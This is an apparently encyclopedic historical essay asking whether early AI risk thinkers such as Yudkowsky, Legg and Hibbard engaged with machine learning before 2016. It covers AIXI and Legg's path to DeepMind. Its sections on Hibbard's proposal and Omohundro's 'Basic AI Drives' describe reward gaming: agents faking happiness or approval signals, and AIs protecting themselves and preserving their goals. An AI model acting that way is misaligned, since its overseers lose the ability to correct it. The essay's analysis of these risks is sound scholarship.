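# Engagement with machine learning by AI risk thinkers before 2016

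## The charge that AI risk thinkers ignored machine learning

Since about 2000, a small number of researchers and writers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and do enormous harm, possibly killing everyone. Nearly all the powerful AI systems of the 2020s are products of machine learning, which fits a system's behaviour to data or experience instead of having people write it by hand. Critics accuse the early AI risk thinkers of ignoring or dismissing machine learning, above all deep learning (the branch that uses many-layered neural networks), in the years when it was becoming the main route to powerful AI. Clara Collier made a recent version of this charge in *More Was Possible*, a book review published by the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. She wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of the early writers, was highly sceptical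 of neural networks for years, and that his core argument stayed the same when the technology changed.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to build a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability. He soon came to see such a machine as dangerous, and the institute began working on how to make it safe. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the concern to a wide audience. Much of the early discussion took place online, on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. But some people who shared the concern worked in universities or companies and belonged to neither institute. Shane Legg, for example, co-founded the AI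 company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The term "AI risk thinkers" covers all of these people here, but much of the dispute depends on whether it should.

### How learning systems work

A spam filter can be programmed by hand or learned from data. A programmer could write the rules, such as blocking any message with the word "lottery" in it. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and a procedure that gives each word a numerical weight and adjusts the weights until the filter's classifications match the marks as closely as possible. The weight for "lottery" comes from the data rather than from the programmer, so different data would produce a different filter.

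A neural network works on the same principle with far more numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer of units, and a deep network has many such layers. To train one to recognise cats, an engineer feeds in the pixels of a labelled photograph, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly to shrink the error. The engineer repeats this for perhaps a million photographs. The result is a working cat detector, but nobody can easily tell from its very long list of weights why it counted a given picture as a cat.

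Neural networks were decades old by 2012. According to Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, better hardware finally let researchers make them large and deep that year, and image recognition was among the early successes. The computing power used to train leading systems had doubled roughly every two years between 1960 and 2010. From then until around 2015, it doubled about every 5.7 months, according to an estimate that Burden and colleagues reproduce.

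In reinforcement learning, the designer sets a numerical reward, and an agent tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring in more reward over time. In an Atari video game, the reward can be the score. The program presses buttons more or less at random at first, and sequences that lead to points become more frequent. A good agent will give up ten points now for a hundred later, because the aim is a high total over time. But the score is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, and an agent that finds an odd way to run up the score without playing properly still meets the criterion it was trained on.

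Reinforcement learning also has a purely mathematical side. A theorist can define a reward-maximising agent by equations, assume it has unlimited computing power and prove things about it without running a program. Studying such an idealised learner is very different from studying a system that somebody has built, trained on data and measured. People who argue about whether AI risk thinkers neglected machine learning do not always say which kind of study they mean.

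### What Collier and Garfinkel say about Yudkowsky

The book under review in *Asterisk* was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Collier recalls that Yudkowsky's blog posts of around 2008 described AI systems that programmers would write by hand, each with a special design. The new book discusses neural networks at length but reaches the old conclusions. Her best example is its point that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to expect alien values that nobody can predict or control. Collier objects that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI. On her reading, his reason then was that a machine's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself. If the conclusion follows either way, the facts about training contribute little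 to it. They might even count against it, she suggests, since today's most capable systems learn from text that humans wrote and pick up human values and habits of thought from it.

Max Harms of MIRI answered Collier the same month. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), he wrote that the argument never depended on a particular architecture. He said the book discusses neural networks because readers know ChatGPT and because these systems illustrate how little their makers understand of what goes on inside them. He also rejected her account of 2006. As he remembers it, the worry then was that nobody knew how to write down the right values by hand, or a process that would arrive at them.

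Harms is relying on memory for that last point. His main point seems right, because a new way of building machines does not refute a theory that abstracts from how they are built. But part of Collier's criticism still holds, since an argument that would read much the same if deep learning had never happened cannot be evidence that its author was following deep learning.

Three years earlier, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel had covered some of the same material in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which collected predictions by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel thought dramatic and overconfident. Several of them bear on machine learning. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would pass the human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began a new programming language, Flare, to help build it. In a 2008 debate with the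 economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers have some deep insights, write an AI clever enough to rewrite its own code, and set off a runaway improvement in its abilities.

Garfinkel thinks this picture came from the AI of its day, which was closer to traditional programming than to machine learning. In this picture, progress comes from coding, training isn't mentioned, and neither computing power nor data matters much. Hanson gave more weight to both, and to that extent his side of the debate has held up better. But he wasn't forecasting deep learning either. Garfinkel notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and which now looks like a dead end.

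Garfinkel acknowledged that his list had limits. He used the word "cherry-picked" in a heading, admitted that he had only skimmed some of the writings he was judging, and gave about even odds that he would end up wanting to correct something. After a long argument in the comments, he explained that he had read through old papers and mailing lists some years before and formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He wrote down the cases that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the beliefs that drove each stage, but he realised that he could not defend this and dropped any claim that they were representative. A reader of the LessWrong link-post of the same title (2022) asked why he had not drawn up a fair list instead.

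The post is decent evidence that one very influential person thought about AI mainly in terms of programming between about 2001 and 2008. It cannot show how typical this was of him, let alone of anyone else, and Garfinkel did not offer it for that purpose. Still, people can easily generalise from Yudkowsky or MIRI to "the early AI risk community", partly because complaints about MIRI are so common within the field. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study from the research organisation FAR AI, every respondent took the risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and many criticised MIRI for various reasons. The interviewer approached some MIRI staff, but none were available, so the study lacks their side.

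### The reply: opacity and timing

The main defence of Yudkowsky came in a reply to Yarrow Bouchard's LessWrong question *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (2023). A veteran of the forum, who had himself taken a strong interest in neural networks in 2008, replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that they could work. He said Yudkowsky objected to them because they were black boxes, which he expected to be far harder to make safe than a system designed from the start to allow mathematical analysis. Yudkowsky did publish a complaint of this kind in 2008.

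On this account, Yudkowsky did get the timing wrong, as did nearly everyone on LessWrong who looked into the matter. The human brain is a kind of neural network, so it was reasonable to think that artificial ones could eventually produce intelligence, but that seemed very far off. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher who was vigorously promoting his laboratory's networks, had little more to show at the time than wins in handwritten digit recognition contests. Collier concedes that Yudkowsky, in doubting deep learning, was like mainstream AI researchers of the time.

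There was already some evidence the other way. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion cited a 2007 lecture at Google by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning. Hinton described a network whose layers narrowed to a bottleneck of a few dozen units and then widened again. He trained it to reproduce its own input, images of handwritten characters, so it needed no labels and could learn from as much data as he could find. A small second network, trained on labelled examples, then learned to match the activity at the bottleneck to particular characters. A hopeful viewer could see this as a leap forward, but most people saw a better way to read handwriting, which seems reasonable.

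One objection to the appeal to opacity, raised elsewhere on the forum by a long-standing believer in neural networks, is that preferring a safer kind of AI is of little use if that kind never had a chance of working. Yudkowsky's mistake also seems to have been about more than dates. In a 2023 interview he said that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, had gone further than he had thought its method would lead, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. His defenders answer that he doubted one particular wave of neural networks rather than neural networks in general. Much of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "neural networks won't work". It can mean that no network will ever think, which Yudkowsky does not appear to have believed, or that scaling up the methods then available would not produce one that does, which he apparently did believe.

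In the defence on LessWrong, Shane Legg is the one exception to the general error about timing. Legg expected deep learning to take off, though the writer thought this was partly because Legg put too much faith in the neuroscience of the 2000s. Legg was also worried about advanced AI. If the person who judged deep learning best was himself an AI risk thinker, evidence about Yudkowsky alone cannot settle the charge against the group.

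### Four claims inside the charge

People who make the charge mean different things by it, and evidence can refute one version without refuting another, so it helps to consider each version separately.

The crudest version of the charge is that AI risk thinkers did not write about learning systems. A handful of papers would be enough to refute this. Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint about the opacity of neural networks, though hostile, already counts as writing about learning systems.

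A more careful critic would say that AI risk thinkers wrote only about idealised learners. Burden and colleagues lend this some support, describing work on the subject before 2014 as largely theoretical and reporting that experiments became more common once deep learning had given people a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. Answering this critic would take experiments on trained systems, or at least proposals for systems that somebody could train, because theorems about perfect reward-maximisers are still about idealised learners.

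Another claim is that AI risk thinkers did not talk with machine learning researchers. Whether they did is independent of what they published, since someone who proves theorems about impossible machines can also argue with engineers. The evidence consists of letters, interviews, meetings, joint papers and grants.

The hardest claim to test is that anyone who did do these things was an exception. Testing it requires a count, and the count depends on who belongs to the group. Limiting the early AI risk community to MIRI and the regulars on LessWrong excludes Legg and Russell and makes the charge truer by definition, while including every computer scientist who ever voiced concern weakens it in the same way. The histories don't help much. For the years from 2000 to the publication of *Superintelligence*, Burden and colleagues concentrate on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so anyone else is bound to look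 like an exception. A comment on the LessWrong link-post raises the possibility that researchers who disagreed with Yudkowsky did not bother to engage with him or the communities around him, in which case a search of the forum would miss them. There is an equal risk of error in the other direction, because anyone who looks for early AI risk thinkers with an interest in machine learning will find some, and a list of them would have the same defect as Garfinkel's list of bad predictions.

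The end of 2015 is a sensible cut-off for judging the charge. Burden and colleagues date a new era of the field from shortly after *Superintelligence*, when the book and the progress of deep learning together drew in researchers and money. Some of these newcomers came because of deep learning, so their interest in it is not evidence about the people who were already there. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined deep networks with reinforcement learning, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, and after that it took no foresight to pay attention. An earlier cut-off, such as 2012, would be too lenient, because neural networks were not yet the leading method and there was less to neglect. The charge is most serious for the three years in between, when the results were already public and anyone worried about powerful AI had every reason to look at them.

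## Early arguments about neural networks and learned goals, 2000 to 2010

In the first years after 2000, Yudkowsky wrote about AI as something that people would design part by part. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided the mind into code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, with many specialised processes that depend on one another. He knew that other people hoped to create AI by training it. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998), he had already explained to a correspondent the difference between programs that manipulate symbols by rules and connectionism, the neural network approach, whose supporters held that nobody could program intelligence explicitly. But his detailed argument about a machine that learns its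 goals was a response to somebody else's proposal.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published the article "Super-Intelligent Machines" in 2001. He thought that laws like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots would always be ambiguous, and he wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into a much more intelligent machine as the source of its rewards, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and use its predictions to choose actions.

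Yudkowsky (2008) gave an example of technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its author expected, in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited. He asked whether a network that had learned to pick out smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley. If it did, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

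Hibbard saw a draft in June 2006 and complained on several mailing lists. He said that he had never proposed using neural networks, that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation, and that he had replaced the idea in 2004 anyway (Hibbard, 2006). In the newer design, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the humans themselves. Another set would learn how to behave, rewarded by the happiness that the first set recognised. In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself, since it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

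Yudkowsky's first answer was that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to name people who held the views he was criticising, and Hibbard had published his in a peer-reviewed journal. Yudkowsky (2006) would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward-maximising agent, but thought it would take far too much space to introduce. So he was already thinking about idealised reinforcement learners in 2006, although his published example was about a neural network.

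A week later Yudkowsky addressed the supposed contradiction. He wrote that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face, just as anyone can tell two different photographs apart, but it might still put both on the same side of a boundary it had learned. Examining a photograph more closely wouldn't help, he argued, because the photograph doesn't contain information about which side it belongs on. He thought the 2004 design had the same fault, because a machine designed to seek human agreement might build tiny molecular speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

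Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what counts as a human, and rely on that agreement to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications. He also wanted the machine to count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no reason to kill unhappy people. His argument is convincing about what such a machine would know, but does less to show what the machine would do once it could produce the signs of agreement itself. Hibbard's later work on utility functions addressed a similar problem.

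They also disagreed about what learning could achieve. Yudkowsky said in passing that reinforcement learning was "not, in fact, adequate to intelligence", which is a claim about capability rather than safety. Hibbard, who wanted to train a superintelligence, thought that it was adequate and that human brains were the proof. But in 2006 he called artificial neural networks of the usual kind, without feedback, certainly inadequate, and was unhappy that anyone might take him for their advocate.

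### Why examples do not settle the concept

Two years later, in an August 2008 blog post called *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a general argument about learning from examples. To illustrate with a very small case, there are 16 possible pictures made of four pixels that are each black or white. A concept, in the sense he needs, sorts every possible picture into "yes" or "no", so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, the other six can still go either way, which leaves $2^6$, or 64, concepts that fit the labels. For any unlabeled picture, 32 of those concepts put it in "yes" and 32 put it in "no".

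Yudkowsky's example was a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible concepts. Labels alone would single out one concept only if the teacher labelled every image. Learning works because every method favours some concepts over others, a preference that researchers call its inductive bias. If this bias differs from the teacher's, the learner can get every training example right and still learn the wrong concept.

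He applied this to Hibbard's proposal with a toy example. The training data contain three smiles, along with frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later cases include galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. The training data fit both a concept that counts molecular smileys as smiles and one that doesn't. If the machine learns the first concept, the teacher won't correct it during training, because the machine is still too weak to make a molecular smiley for the teacher to label.

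This is orthodox machine learning theory. Yudkowsky pointed out that the usual statistical guarantees hold only when the training cases and the later cases come from the same source. The counting by itself proves very little about danger, because it applies equally to face recognition programs, which do work on faces they have never seen. His conclusion depends on the change of circumstances, since a superintelligence would meet, and create, things unlike anything in its training.

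Deep learning has given Hibbard's side an example to cite. In later arguments on LessWrong, some participants noted that neural networks had learned very accurately what human faces look like, and suggested that networks might learn human values in the same way. Others replied that a powerful AI will surely model human values somewhere in its picture of the world, but that its goal has to be right before it becomes powerful. The success with faces does not settle this disagreement.

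*Magical Categories* also argues that smiles are the wrong target, regardless of how well Hibbard's machine generalises. Even if it learned exactly what people mean by a smile, a superintelligence would do best by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles and making more of them.

### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the point about generalisation with a story in both the chapter and the post. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and kept the rest for testing. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new pictures, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.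 Testing could not reveal this because the test photographs came from the same days.

Yudkowsky warned his readers that the story "might or might not be fact", and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions, found no original source. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, whose tanks they were and what cue the network used. The weather also varies, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who told the story in print in 1992, put the tanks in sunshine. In an article that year, he and Stuart Dreyfus called it a legend, but he didn't call it that in his book. *Detecting Tanks*, the record of another search for the source, ruled out a well-known collection of test images because the 1992 version predates it.

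The tank story had some real research behind it. In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. By Kanal's account it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentions no problem with the weather. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky in 2013 to say that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, after a talk on detecting tanks, he had stood up and said that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay suggests that other people repeated his remark until it was taken for a finding. That seems likely, although nobody has shown that Fredkin was talking about Kanal's system.

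The argument doesn't depend on the legend, because the same essay describes milder, documented cases. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros reported in 2011 that a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% accuracy when tested on another. A 2019 study found that an image classifier was identifying horses by the copyright watermark on the pictures. Systems do learn the wrong features, but in Torralba and Efros's tests they kept much of their accuracy when the photographs changed. The failure in the tank story is total, which suited Yudkowsky's purpose but exaggerates what usually happens.

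### The posts of November and December 2008

Critics who say Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks are mostly thinking of some blog posts from late 2008. The posts contain claims about how people advertised neural networks, whether the networks would lead to general intelligence, and whether anyone could make them safe.

Yudkowsky's post of 17 November is mainly about how neural networks were advertised. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* reposted a summary of it, which says that people present logical AI and neural networks as two sides of a grand conflict when they are only two designs among many. Yudkowsky complained that enthusiasts inferred the promise of neural networks from the failure of logic, as if nothing else were possible. The later success of neural networks doesn't refute this complaint, which was about a bad argument for them. He also explained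 backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, and said that it worked well in practice on a wide class of problems. He admired a running robot whose controller had about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation.

Yudkowsky's view of what neural networks could achieve is less clear. In the November post he said that thirty years without success did not justify any particular conclusion. Three weeks later, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he recalled someone asking whether he was using neural networks in his work on AI. He had answered, "I think emphatically not." He then listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. He granted that copying the brain in detail, or re-running evolution on an enormous computer, would eventually work, but did not say the same of buying a computer as powerful as the brain and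 running the best neural network algorithms on it. A few days later he wrote that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture and deep insight, and that a well-designed mind would need less data and computation than a human.

Later events refuted this. A LessWrong reader had already objected, when *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* brought the post back for discussion, that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform the alternatives even though nobody understands them. Then in May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, at the time the largest neural network anyone had trained. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how neural networks kept benefiting from greater size, which surprised most observers, including the essay's own writer. The makers of GPT-3 and its successors did not first need the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky thought they would. Some of his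 defenders suggest that he may have seen the potential of neural networks and kept quiet for safety's sake. He left no sealed prediction to support this, and his published writing suggests the opposite.

He was more definite about safety. In the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter, he complained that neural networks were opaque, that nobody could easily make them transparent, and that the people who had perfected them had not been thinking about long-term safety. His nightmare was a world with many mature, powerful AI techniques, none of which could be used to build a safe AI without redoing decades of work. He wasn't entirely consistent about opacity, since in the November post he called a neural network more analysable than the logic programs of the day, which relied on whatever their programmers typed in. Events have neither refuted nor established the claim that opaque systems can't be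 made safe. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has said that researchers still do not know what these networks do.

### Neural networks and their rivals in 2008

Yudkowsky's doubts were ordinary for the time, as Collier concedes, and Legg's early faith in neural networks was unusual. Many machine learning researchers in 2008 preferred support vector machines, which separate labelled examples by the widest possible margin, or Bayesian networks, which represent how probable things are given one another. Torralba and Efros were still using support vector machines for their photographs in 2011. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, who had quickly given up on neural networks in the 1980s for lack of computing power. Under the November post, a commenter using the name of the AI pioneer Marvin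 Minsky was harsher than Yudkowsky and accused neural network researchers of hiding what their systems could not learn.

Yudkowsky preferred Bayesian networks, and he liked that a program could learn them from unlabelled data. At a conference that November he asked Norvig about Google's translation system, which had learned Arabic from a huge body of text although nobody on the team spoke it. Norvig said the team had started with a proper Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it. So by 2008 Yudkowsky was following some machine learning, and the part he liked was respectable. He doubted neural networks, the part that later succeeded. Most experts did too, but that is less of an excuse for someone whose work was to foresee where AI was going.

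Another early AI risk thinker, Steve Omohundro, had done machine learning research in the early 1990s, working with Andreas Stolcke on learning statistical models of sequences from examples and with Christoph Bregler on computer lip-reading. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) he argued that a sufficiently advanced AI with almost any goal, even winning at chess, will tend to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and keep its goal from changing, because each of these helps it achieve the goal. He said this applies to neural networks, as well as to theorem provers, expert systems and several other kinds of system. His argument assumes that a system already has a goal, however it was acquired, and does not draw on how neural networks learn.

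## Shane Legg and the founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg is the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI risk thinkers ignored machine learning. He worried about superhuman AI from the early 2000s, expected neural networks to succeed when most researchers did not, and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, the company that made deep reinforcement learning famous. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. This led him to return to university, and in 2003 he began a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland, where Marcus Hutter supervised his work on AIXI.

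### How AIXI works

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined Ray Solomonoff's 1960s method for predicting sequences with decision theory. The result is an agent that repeatedly receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Its environment is everything that produces the observations and rewards.

AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it starts with every environment that a computer program could describe, including random ones if a program can compute their probabilities. It gives each a starting weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth.

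The weights are a precise form of Occam's razor, the rule that favours the simplest explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the rule with a question from an IQ test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone says 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and it gives 58 for $k = 5$. People prefer 10 because "add two" is a much shorter rule.

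After each observation, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to what happened. Environments that gave it a low probability lose influence, and those that gave it zero probability drop out. Before acting, AIXI considers every possible future, averages the total reward over the remaining environments according to their weights, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It then observes the result and repeats the process.

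No computer can run AIXI. There is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that does something, and even with one, the agent would have far too many futures to consider. Hutter's paper included a version with limits on time and memory, but in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he still described AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

AIXI is also perfect only on average. Legg and Hutter imagined a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. A sensible player learns to say yes every time, but when the player says yes to the thirteenth note, the man shoots them. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter did not count this as intelligence, which in their view consists of choosing what the evidence favours.

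### Measuring intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence itself. They surveyed psychologists' definitions and took the common element to be success at achieving goals in many different environments. In symbols, the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $\mu$ is one of them, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The agent scores between 0 and 1 in each environment, and simpler environments count for more.

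A toy version has just two environments. One, which comes from their paper, pays the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time. The other is chess. Suppose that the button game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10 (chess would really take far more), which makes the weights 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess program that wins every game but always presses the same button has

$$\Upsilon = \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{1024} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

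A simple learner that remembers its last few moves might discover the alternating pattern in time to collect half the reward in the button game, and get nothing at chess:

$$\Upsilon = \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{1024} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

The learner scores 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the score uses.

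One weakness of the measure is that the length of a description depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for chess and a clumsy one for alternating buttons, the toy version's description lengths of 3 and 10 could swap, and the chess program would then win by 1/8 to 1/2,048. Legg and Hutter thought that the choice would make little difference for reasonable languages. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*), Legg called the choice of language an unresolved part of the problem and said he now takes human intelligence in a human-like environment as the natural reference point. The original measure is still used, for example in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

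The work described so far concerns an idealised learner and arguably has nothing to do with neural networks. But Legg was also interested in programs that approximate the ideal. At a talk in London in October 2009, he described one called MC-AIXI (Wood (2009), *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*). It had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and a simple Pac-Man without knowing the best strategies at the start, and was moving on to draughts. Two years later, when he was affiliated with DeepMind, Legg was still trying to turn the universal intelligence measure into a practical test (Legg and Veness (2011), *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

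### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Legg defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in June 2008. The university's notice of the defense lists Jürgen Schmidhuber as his second adviser (USI, 2008). After several chapters of theorems, the thesis ends by discussing what superintelligent machines would mean for the world (Legg, 2008). Legg thought that such a machine would have nearly absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity. The thesis won him a $10,000 prize named after the Singularity Institute, so the institute's circle knew his work well.

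Legg disagreed with that circle about whether an AI could be proved friendly. Yudkowsky wanted a "Friendly AI", whose makers would know before they switched it on that it would be good for humanity. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 blog essay, recalls that about ten years earlier Legg thought he had sketched a proof that nobody could prove an AI friendly, but the sketch turned out not to be solid.

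His thesis did contain a related result about prediction that held up. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, a slightly longer program can run the predictor and output a different digit from the predicted one every time. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can predict all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be complex. Legg also showed that very powerful predictors exist but that mathematical analysis cannot discover them, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what any formal system can prove.

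The essay used this as an analogy for safety, suggesting that if mathematicians can't find the powerful algorithms, perhaps they can't prove them friendly either. A commenter who had read only an outline of the thesis objected that proving an AI is safe *if* it is powerful doesn't require proving that it is powerful. The objection seems right, and it removes most of the relevance of Legg's theorem to Friendly AI without refuting the theorem itself.

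In autumn 2008 Legg argued with Yudkowsky in the comments under Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In the post, Yudkowsky described realising in 2002 that his early AI designs would have been deadly, and resolving to write no code until he knew it was safe. Legg thought this order of work was itself risky. He argued that people who try to solve friendliness without a concrete design for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) will probably miss important things, and that they will take longer than people who ignore the problem, so they won't be the first to build AGI.

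Yudkowsky replied that friendliness isn't something to add later. In his view, Friendly AI research was AGI research that excluded unstable designs. He told Legg that anyone who pays attention to rivals and time pressure will never see what solving the problem requires, and that doing better than others would not be enough to succeed.

Legg answered that the institute was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers he had spoken to thought worrying about safety was nuts. He therefore preferred a first superintelligence "that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because nobody had considered safety. He aimed to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since it was likely to be the one that mattered.

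Another commenter objected that there is no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that it is a good place to go. The commenter said that if Legg had a plan with even a 1% chance of success that he could justify, he already had a crude design for a Friendly AI and would be right to use it if disaster were otherwise nearly certain, but that nobody had such a plan.

In a 2009 blog post about funding, Legg compared the institute's approach to betting everything on a single, heavily constrained horse. He preferred an organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that stalled. Safety work would continue in the background until a team made serious progress, and then everyone would concentrate on making that team's design safe. But by this argument, anyone who wants influence over the first powerful machine has to help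 build it, or pay people who do, which may make it arrive sooner.

### Legg's forecasts

Legg's October 2009 talk fell on Halloween, and the last of its 43 slides was a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Legg assumed that by then desktop computers would be about as fast as the supercomputers of 2009, researchers would have powerful versions of deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network), and neuroscientists would understand how the brain does reinforcement learning. Many groups would build brain-like AI, and some would get time on the largest machines, but there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

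He explained the reasoning two months later in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual review of his predictions. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, so everything depended on finding the right algorithms. Neuroscience, in his view, already gave a good outline of reinforcement learning in the brain. The cortex was the "really tough nut to crack", and he thought neuroscientists probably wouldn't understand it in time to help much. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and similar methods would be good enough to do the cortex's job. When a reader asked what to study, he recommended papers by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, almost three years before the image recognition success of 2012.

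Legg put the most likely date for roughly human-level AGI at 2025 and the average at 2028, with a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, another AI risk thinker, asked how he could be so confident when other clever people disagreed, and gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

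In 2011 Legg answered questions that a LessWrong member was sending to AI researchers. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He was less confident than in 2009, when his forecast left only 10% for everything outside 2018 to 2036. He named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" if that meant within about a year of human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

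Legg repeated the view he had put to Yudkowsky on whether safety should come before AGI. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until people had a concrete idea of how AGI would work. A reader objected that understanding a kind of machine is different from building it, so researchers could map out the possible designs and check that they are safe before building any. That May, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made a point closer to Legg's. He told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, that there was a good chance new tools for understanding AGI design would make the institute's current work moot (GiveWell (2011)).

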